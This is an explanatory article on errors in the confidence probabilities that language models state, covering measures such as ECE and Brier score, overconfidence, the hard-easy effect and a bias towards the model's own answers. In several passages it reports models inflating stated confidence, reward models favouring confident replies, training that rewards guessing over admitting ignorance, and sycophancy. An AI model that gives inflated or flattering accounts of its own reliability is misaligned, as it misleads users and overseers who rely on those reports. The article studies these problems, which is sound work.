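# Errors in the Probabilities That Language Models Report: Self-Assessment Bias, Prompt Wording and the Gap from Actual Outputs

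## What a reported probability refers to and how its error is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a probability to nearly anything they write. A model may answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra and add that it is 90% sure, or give a candidate a 35% chance of winning an election. A probability that a model writes in its reply, in digits or in words, is a *reported probability*. A reported probability that one particular answer is correct is a *stated confidence*. Users rely on these numbers to judge how far to trust an answer, and software that acts on a model's output can use them to determine whether to go ahead or call in a person. The numbers are often wrong, for largely unrelated reasons. To tell those reasons apart, we need to know something about how a model produces the number and what the number is supposed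 to match.

### How a model comes to write "90%"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8, and the second has probability 0.75 given the first, the answer has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Long answers get small probabilities even when they are good, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities instead. The term *token probabilities* covers all three measures. They come from the model's computation and do not appear in the reply, and many commercial models do not expose them.

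At a setting called temperature 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. Messing points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that temperature 0 hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, since a token with probability 0.55 then looks as certain as one with 0.99. Runs at temperature 0 can also differ. Messing cites a measurement in which irregularities in the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points. The model's *output distribution* is how often each possible answer would appear over many runs of the same prompt.

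The model generates the "90" in "90% sure" by the same process as the rest of its reply, picking one or two tokens from a probability distribution over "90", "95", "80" and other options. No step copies the answer's token probability into the reply. Training may have taught the model to write numbers that correspond to something real, but only experiments can show whether it has.

A model trained only to predict text is a *base model*. Developers usually train it further on requests and suitable replies, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*. It receives a conversation as one long string, in which a *chat template* marks the user and assistant turns. Templates can also add text. Kim and Kang (2026) note in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the templates of Alibaba's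 Qwen2.5 models insert a default instruction that the user never typed.

Researchers get a stated confidence by asking the model for one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced a prompt for this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which Kim and Kang reuse. The user turn asks the model to give only its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. Tian and colleagues also tried asking for the answer first and the probability in a second turn, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Researchers can also ask for a probability before the model attempts an answer. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, each model receives only the task instruction and estimates its chance of success five times, and the mean is used as its confidence.

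### Three targets for one number

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia 100 times at temperature 1. The model answers Canberra in 60 runs and Sydney or Melbourne in the other 40, and it reports 90% confidence in every run. How large is the error in the reported 90%?

If the reported probability refers to whether the claim is true, the ideal report in a run that produced Canberra was 100%, so the model's report of 90% was 10 points too low. In a run that produced Sydney, the same report was 90 points too high. A single run can only show one of these two errors, so checks against truth need many answers. Over all 100 runs, the average overstatement is (40 × 90 − 60 × 10) / 100 = 30 points.

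Statisticians disagree about what an ideal probability forecast would be. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes one approach that treats a forecast as an estimate of the event's "true" probability and another that treats it as an estimate of the outcome itself, coded 1 or 0. The paper adopts the second because outcomes can be observed.

Comparing the report with the token probability of the answer gives a different error. If the model assigns 0.45 to the string "Canberra" straight after the question, the report is 45 points too high. The 0.45 is lower than the 60 runs in 100 that gave the right answer because the model can also give that answer in other strings, such as "It's Canberra", each with its own probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans made this objection in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), arguing that token probabilities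 express uncertainty over how to word a claim, so a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each wording.

The token probability also depends on the *scoring context*, the text that precedes the answer when a researcher measures its probability. Kim and Kang scored fixed answers from five instruction-tuned models after a bare question, then again in the prompt that had produced them. Their mean token probability rose from .149 to .732. An answer therefore has no single token probability, and the 45-point gap holds for only one scoring context. Some researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the token probability of that verdict instead of the answer's own. They compute it as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the first token of the reply.

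The last target is the frequency of right answers under repeated sampling. The model gave the right answer in 60% of runs, so its reported 90% is 30 points too high. The average error against truth over runs of one question is the same, because scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 gives an average equal to the frequency of right answers. Measuring this frequency requires pooling replies that mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second model that reduces each reply to a short standard answer, so the probability of "Canberra" is the sum of the probabilities of all strings that mean Canberra. *Blind Spots* uses the same kind of target, comparing predicted success with each model's own success rate over repeated attempts.

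The same 90% is therefore 10 points too low, 90 too high, 45 too high or 30 too high, and which of these counts as the error depends on what the prompt asked. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) separates asking whether an answer is correct, which is a question about the world, from asking whether the model will answer correctly, which is a question about the model. If the prompt asked whether Canberra is the capital, a gap between 90% and 60% does not prove a mistake, because the model reports its confidence after writing the answer, and a second look at that answer can add information that the first attempt lacked. Conversely, a model that answers Sydney in all 100 runs and reports 100% matches its own output distribution exactly, even though every answer is wrong.

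Some researchers nonetheless want models to convey how often they would give the same answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) counts a reply as faithful when the decisiveness of its wording roughly matches the consistency of the model's answers under repeated sampling. A reader would like to know that another run might have produced the answer Sydney.

For some models, the frequency of an answer also indicates fairly well how likely it is to be true. Nakkiran and colleagues took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and compared it with accuracy on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, meaning that answers with a 70% share were right about 70% of the time. Calibration was not reliably good for instruction-tuned models, or for base models that wrote out their reasoning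 first. The three targets can therefore differ widely for the chat models that most people use.

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Most studies compare stated confidence with correctness over hundreds or thousands of answers and summarise the result with one or more of three measures. For each answer, the measures need only a confidence *p* between 0 and 1, and a label *y* that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A set of ten answers, all reported at 0.9 and seven of them right, shows how the measures differ.

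*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The researcher sorts the *N* answers into bins, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers *n* in that bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

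Here all ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The seven right answers contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, and the three wrong ones contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each. The total is 2.50, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.25.

*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. If seven right and three wrong answers all receive the same confidence, all 21 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, the value for no discrimination between right and wrong answers.

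Two other sets of reports on the same ten answers show why one measure is not enough.

| Reports on ten answers, seven of them right | ECE (bins of width 0.1) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for the right ones, 0.85 for the wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

A model that writes 0.7 every time has a perfect ECE, but its probabilities do not show which three answers are wrong. The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the three even though it ranks its answers perfectly. Only the Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true frequency. However, a single Brier score such as 0.22 does not show which fault produced it.

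Another problem with ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins. Putting the answers in the last row into a single bin would lower their ECE from 0.29 to 0.22. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Tian and colleagues describe their version as averaging squared gaps. Small differences between the ECE figures of different papers therefore mean little. The choice may matter less within one study. When Kim and Kang tried three other estimators, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.027 or less on average.

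These error measures are not hard to compute, but developers rarely publish them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most evidence on reported probabilities comes from outside researchers, who often work with smaller open models.

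AUROC can be computed for any yes-or-no outcome, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses this to test whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate later step, which the first step had not mentioned, they chose whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across four models and two question sets, confidence on a worded scale separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only .53 to .65, compared with .62 to .80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of .13, compared with .018 for token probabilities.

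If a model withholds any answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, confidence will predict well whether the model answers, even if confidence carries only evidence about truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shares with token probability. The remainder still predicted the choice to answer or withhold, but predicted correctness at close to chance. This is decent evidence that stated confidence partly reflects something other than the three targets, closer to a disposition to stand by the answer.

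ECE compares reports only with correctness, so comparing them with token probabilities or sampling frequencies requires other measures. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses correlation and distance, but warns that correlation can be high even when every report is far too large, and that distance can be small just because both numbers stay near the same value on every question. Work on faithfulness uses one minus the average absolute gap between expressed and sampled confidence, as *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) explains. The Canberra example would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A common refinement gives equal weight to every level of sampled confidence, so that a model cannot score well just by being consistent on most questions and always sounding certain. A model that always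 sounds certain scores 0.5 on this version, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts current models at 0.5 to 0.7.

### The parts of an error

These measures give the size of an error and leave its source open. For that it helps to write one report on one question as a sum:

$$R = T + b + w + e$$

*T* is whichever of the three targets the researcher has chosen. The bias *b* is the same for all wordings and repeats. The wording effect *w* depends on how the prompt is phrased, and *e* varies each time the same prompt is run. If the target is the sampling frequency, the 90% might break down as 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01. The bias is the *systematic error*, and *w* and *e* together make up the *variable error*.

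Squaring *R* − *T* and averaging over wordings and runs gives

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[(R-T)^2\bigr]=b^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2$$

provided that the cross terms (*b* times *w*, and so on) average to zero. They do if *w* and *e* each have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Both conditions come free when *b* is the average error over all wordings and runs, *w* is the distance of one wording's average from the overall average, and *e* is the distance of one run from its wording's average. The assumptions with real content are that the target is a fixed number, that it is the same for every wording, and that the wordings in the experiment are a random draw from the population the researcher cares about. With a bias of 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.08 for wording and 0.03 for repeats, the mean squared error is 0.0625 + 0.0064 + 0.0009 = 0.0698, nearly all of it bias.

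Messing estimates components like these over many test items at once and needs stronger assumptions. These are that effects add up, with interactions between at most two factors, that random effects are independent with mean zero, and that prompt variants are interchangeable. Variants are interchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same. "How sure are you that this is correct?" and "How often would you give this answer?" are not interchangeable because they ask about different quantities, so the difference between the replies is not a wording effect.

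The bias differs between questions, if only because a report cannot exceed 100%, so a model cannot overstate a target of 0.95 by 0.25. A model that overstates by 0.2 on half the questions and understates by 0.2 on the rest has an average bias of zero but a mean squared error of at least 0.04. Checking reports against the truth adds another term to the error, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. If the model reports 0.9 in every run and is right in 60% of them, its Brier score is 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.33. The second term, 0.24, would remain even if the model reported 0.6 every time. Only reports that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones can reduce it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) splits improvements in the Brier score into bias, information about the outcome, and noise. Among its forecasting models, the one trained with the Brier score as its reward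 improved mainly through information and hardly at all through reduced noise.

In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the average of errors bias and reserved "noise" for their variability, though people often use "noise" loosely for all of this. By his definitions, a steady overstatement of 25 points is bias, and no number of repeats will shrink it.

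Wording effects are a harder case. To a researcher who draws phrasings at random they are variable. To a company that has built one prompt into its product they are a fixed shift, and in its data they look exactly like bias. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the general formula for the mean of *m* samples whose errors have total variance *V* and correlation *γ*:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=b^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{m}$$

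If all the samples use one wording drawn at random, *γ* is the share of the variance that comes from wording. In the example above, *γ* is 0.0064 / 0.0073, or about 88%, so a thousand repeats would remove about 12% of the variance and none of the bias.

The shares can be just as uneven in real experiments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put moral questions to 23 model configurations in many forms, and repeats accounted for a median of 9.8% of the variation across forms. The models rated acceptability instead of reporting probabilities, so the figure does not carry over directly. An experiment with a single run per wording cannot separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how prompt changes affect benchmark scores, therefore treats its prompt component as an upper bound that may include some run-to-run variation.

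### History

The practice dates from May 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The training label was the share of problems of that type that it had answered correctly. On new problems with several correct answers, the written confidences had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 37.4% for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the written confidences did worse, at 15.5% against 10.4%. In July, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic measured P(True) in models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained them to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer. They took both numbers from the model's computation, not from the text of its reply. In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed that instruction-tuned models could write usable confidences without special training. On trivia questions,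 ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the figures were 0.389 and 0.451.

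## Overconfidence and the bias towards the model's own answers

ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. A model that is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2 whether it reports 90% or 50% confidence. *Overconfidence* is the mean stated confidence over a set of questions minus the share of answers that are right, so the model is overconfident by 20 points in the first case and underconfident by 20 in the second. When measured with a single prompt, overconfidence estimates the bias *b* against the truth, averaged over questions, plus the effect of that prompt's wording.

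The *hard-easy effect* is the tendency for overconfidence to be largest on hard questions and to shrink as questions get easier, until it becomes underconfidence. A model can show a strong hard-easy effect without being overconfident on average. A model has *ownership bias* if it states higher confidence in an answer shown as its own than in the same answer shown as the user's. Measuring this bias doesn't require knowing the right answer, because it is the difference between two stated confidences. Even an underconfident model could have it.

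### How overconfident models are

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models to answer eight sets of questions and state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, while AUROC only rose from 0.51 to 0.63. GPT-4 was better calibrated partly because it was right more often. When prompted to reason step by step on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it answered 93.6% correctly and reported 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064.

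These models are long out of date, but newer ones err in the same direction. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six question sets. They preregistered the study, fixing their analyses before running it. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points on average.

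That average depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a different mix might have reversed its sign. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and on HaluEval, where they rated ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false. On science questions and SAT reading passages, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident.

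Michael and colleagues dropped replies they could not parse, including 54 hedged replies with phrases such as "maybe", and kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This left only 86 of the 230 LSAT questions, so the result for logic puzzles is based on a selected minority of the questions.

Another weakness of public test questions is that models may have seen them in training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, avoided this by generating yes-or-no reasoning problems with an algorithm. All five models they tested were overconfident. On average, o1 overestimated its chance of being right by 20% and GPT-3.5 by 60%, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 in between. The models differed widely in accuracy but reported similar confidence, so the less accurate ones were more overconfident.

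The study also tested people recruited online, who each answered ten of the problems. They were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but were far less overconfident than those models. They estimated their accuracy at 70%.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test five times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Fewer than 2% of answers changed in each repeat and the confidences were nearly identical, so the overstatement is systematic.

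Overconfidence also spreads to users. In a second experiment, people answered questions, saw the answer of one of the three most accurate models, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by between 5.6 and 7 points, but their overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. Showing the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further.

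### The hard-easy effect

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes too little with difficulty. Suppose a model's confidence is 40% plus half its true chance of being right. On questions it gets right 90% of the time, it reports 85%, which is 5 points too low. On questions it gets right 30% of the time, it reports 55%, which is 25 points too high. The same rule produces both errors, so the underconfidence on easy questions needs no separate explanation.

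Testing this requires questions that differ in difficulty and in nothing else. Michael and colleagues built such a set, called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and reports the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. For a guess *ŷ*, a margin of *r* years, a minimum age *a* and a sex *s*, it is

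$$p(\hat y,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where *S* is the chance that a person who has reached age *a* lives to age *i*, and *q* is the chance of dying at that age. The target is then a probability and not a single outcome, so researchers can check one report on its own. (They had planned to score each guess as simply right or wrong, and list the change among their deviations from the preregistration.) Difficulty is one minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve.

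With a margin of one year, the models reported an average probability of 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. Models marketed as reasoning models differed greatly from ordinary chat models, which is not visible in these averages.

| LifeEval results | Mean confidence | Mean actual probability | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty |
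|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column is the slope of a regression. The slope is 1 for a model that guesses well and always reports the same confidence, because each added point of difficulty lowers the actual probability by a point while the reported confidence stays the same. Claude Haiku 3 therefore barely adjusted its confidence to the task. The reasoning models were not overconfident on average, but they still showed a weak hard-easy effect. Their confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

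LifeEval probably makes the models look better than they are, though. Its questions state the margin of error, so anyone can see that one year is harder than 20, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Ordinary questions carry no such sign of how likely the model is to get them wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of each task in a graduate economics exam. The models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest hardly tracked their success rate. Adding a red herring also did the most harm on tasks that the model had rated easy.

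Sun and colleagues compared accuracy at different levels of confidence. When confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, but only about 5 points for people. People who were completely sure were right 81% of the time, similar to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but people who reported 50% confidence were right 54% of the time. Their overconfidence disappeared as they became less sure, while the models' overconfidence grew.

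They interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to be least aware of how little they know. A simpler reading is that the models' confidence partly tracks which answers are weaker, but on far too narrow a scale. If a model reports confidence only between 80% and 100% while its accuracy varies much more, each point of confidence corresponds to several points of accuracy, which would explain the slope of 2.5. People spread their reports over the whole scale, with nearly 35% of answers at exactly 50%.

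### Ownership bias

In the studies described so far, models rated either an answer they had just given or one supplied by a researcher, but the studies did not directly compare the two situations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, after working out how much of the overconfidence comes from training and how much from the chat format.

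The researchers tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran each in three variants: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with the question as plain text, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers first measured confidence from the token probabilities of the letters A to D, without asking the models to state it. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE to 0.220, so instruction tuning accounted for about five sixths of the total increase in ECE. That increase was smallest for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and largest for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421.

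Next they asked the model about each of the four options in turn, including those it would not have chosen. They used three methods: P(True), a percentage, and a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The last row of the table comes from the ownership test, which used the same questions.

| Mean ECE over six models | Token probability of the option | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
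|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template, answer in the user's turn | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

The ECE figures for percentages and phrases are very high partly because the design scores all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that reported 80% for all four options would have an ECE of 0.55. These figures are not comparable with ECE figures for a model's chosen answers, such as those of Xiong and colleagues. Adding the chat template lowered ECE in six of the 18 combinations of model and method, so its effect is less consistent than the averages suggest.

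In the ownership test, the researchers asked the model how confident it was in an option, which they wrote either into the assistant's turn or into the user's turn with the question. Average confidence was higher when it was in the assistant's turn, by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases. All 18 differences were positive and statistically significant, though some were tiny. With percentages, the difference was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

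The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, with mean differences ranging from 0.075 to 0.196. The only commercial model in the study, GPT-5.2, showed differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 on MMLU. It is also the newest model in any of these experiments on overconfidence, so they don't measure how large the bias is in the models of late 2026.

The MMLU test measures *attribution*, the effect of labelling an answer as the model's. The name "ownership bias" can also suggest *authorship*, the effect of the model having actually produced the answer, which the test does not measure. The researchers put the answers in the assistant's turn, and at least three quarters of them were answers the model had not picked, since it picks only one option out of four. Measuring authorship would require comparing answers that a model generated with equally good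 answers from elsewhere, all shown in the same turn.

Even the effect of attribution is not quite isolated. In the prompts for percentages and phrases, the assistant version asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, while the user version asks about "the answer". The assistant version also spreads the exchange over more turns. Some of the difference could come from the word "your", and using neutral wording in both conditions would show how much.

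Language models are known to be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with what the user says or seems to believe. If sycophancy had been the main influence on confidence, answers in the user's turn would have received higher ratings than those in the assistant's turn. It may still have raised the ratings of the user's answers, in which case the measured difference understates the preference for the assistant's answers.

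### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the bias to reduce calibration error. The model answers as usual, and software then puts the question and the answer into a fresh user message and asks how likely the answer is to be right. The technique needs no retraining and works on commercial models that expose only text. On MMLU it cut mean ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three methods of eliciting confidence. The resulting ECE was better than the base models' 0.340 with phrases, but remained worse than the base models' with percentages and P(True).

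Xiong and colleagues tried a similar method in 2023, collecting an answer in one chat session and asking for its probability in another, reasoning that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Of their prompting strategies, this one had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4.

How much the remedy improves the reports, as opposed to merely lowering them, is harder to tell. When three quarters of the rated answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence across the board will reduce ECE. The Brier score gives a useful comparison. A model that wrote 25% for every option would score

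$$\frac{3\times0.25^2+0.75^2}{4}=0.1875$$

With the answer in the user's turn, the mean Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. On average, these corrected reports were at best slightly better than always reporting the same probability. Some models did much better, including the two Qwen3 models, which scored 0.060 and 0.064 with phrases. No constant report could achieve those scores, so their confidence must have separated right options from wrong ones. The same models scored 0.476 and 0.492 with the answer in the assistant's turn, so that label had made their reports much less informative.

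In practice, a user wants a confidence for the one answer the model gave, and that answer is right far more often than one time in four. The tests on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and open-ended MMLU are closer to this situation because they rate a single answer per question, and their mean reduction in ECE was between 0.063 and 0.181. A model that is already underconfident on easy questions could get worse, because the method lowers confidence regardless of difficulty. The evidence also covers only questions with definite answers, and the researchers note that the method doesn't change the model's weights and so doesn't remove the cause of the bias.

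### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that replacing a right answer with a wrong one often changes a model's confidence very little, even though moving an answer from one turn to another can change it by 20 or 30 points. They collected up to 30 different answers to each trivia question, or took the four options of a multiple-choice question. For each answer, they computed the model's probability distribution over confidence expressions, such as the digits 0 to 9. They compared the distributions for pairs of answers to the same question using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

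Near-zero values are not always a fault. With four options, three of the six possible pairs consist of two wrong answers, and a perfect judge would give both the same low confidence. The masking test is stronger evidence of a problem. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens of the same length, and the models still reported high confidence. With the answers in place, the models' confidences separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, as one would expect if confidence did not depend on the answer.

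Seo and colleagues conclude that this *answer-independence* is a primary cause of overconfidence, and support the claim by training models to remove it. They showed each model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and trained it to produce different confidence distributions for the two, with higher confidence in the right one. For Gemma 2 9B, ECE on trivia fell from 0.219 to 0.062 and AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774. Accuracy hardly changed, and after training, confidence dropped when the answer was masked.

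The training shows that the model can take the answer into account. It is weaker evidence about what caused the poor calibration, because rewarding a model for rating right answers above wrong ones should improve calibration whatever the cause. An older method, ConfTuner, trains confidence against correctness without pairing answers, and it reached an ECE of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.827 on the same trivia questions.

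Full independence is also hard to reconcile with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which examined the model's internal computation. A linear readout of the model's state explained about 20% of the variation in confidence just before the answer and about 75% just after it. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the question and answer fit together, and that this step is separate from producing the answer.

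The two findings may be compatible, since they concern different comparisons. A readout can succeed across many questions because some questions get higher confidence than others, even if swapping the answer to any one question barely changes the confidence. Seo and colleagues measured only the effect of swapping answers. They also used small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and questions with short answers.

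Together with the ownership results, this suggests that the reported number sometimes depends less on an answer's content than on its place in the conversation. This does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 70B hardly reacted to the change of turn when it reported percentages, and the Qwen3 models were good at distinguishing right options from wrong ones once the label was removed.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

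In RLHF, the rewards usually come from a *reward model*, a second network trained to score replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether these scores favour confident replies. They attached a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy of each reply and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with the high confidence, even when people had rejected the reply itself. Training on such scores therefore rewards a model for reporting high confidence regardless of its answer.

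It is less clear whether a biased reward model causes overconfidence in ordinary training. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training, and compared its ECE before and after on six question sets. When the model answered without written reasoning, ECE rose on two sets and fell on four. When some of the training prompts asked for a confidence, ECE rose on five of the six. They then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Training with this reward model lowered ECE below its starting value on all six sets. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence when training includes explicit confidences. The evidence is mixed for training that never asks for them, since Mistral 7B's ECE also rose on five of six sets, but by less than 0.02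 each time.

Reward models cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models in the ownership study were trained without one and already had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.393 when they reported percentages. Instruction tuning increased this error.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate because training and most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, a guess would earn 2*p* − 1 points on average, and guessing would be better only if *p* were above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks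 score answers.

This explains well why models answer questions when they should decline, but it explains inflated percentages less well. On a test that counts only right answers, stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so a model could guess and report 10% confidence without losing a point. The two may still be linked, because Kumaran's results show that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will keep its answer than of whether the answer is correct. If grading trains models to commit to their guesses, and the reported number partly reflects that commitment, then grading would raise the number too. No experiment described here tests this whole chain.

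Models might also have picked up confident phrases as a habit of speech. Xiong and colleagues suspected this when they saw how closely the reported numbers resembled the way people talk. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for evidence of this habit in the training data of open models. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a confidence and the reported number. They estimated each text's influence on the model's confidence by checking whether training on the text would move the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on the reported confidence. They then divided the number of comparisons in which the question-related texts had more influence by the number in which they had less. A ratio below 1 means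 that generic language about confidence had more influence.

The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for OLMo-7B. Only OLMo2-13B fits the hypothesis, and not by much, since its ratio means that topical texts won about 44% of the comparisons. The method finds texts by shared words, so it can miss relevant ones, and Xia and colleagues describe their separation of the two kinds of influence as coarse. They also did not establish that a lower ratio goes with greater overconfidence. The habit-of-speech explanation easily accounts for round numbers between 80% and 100%, but the training data so far offer little support for it.

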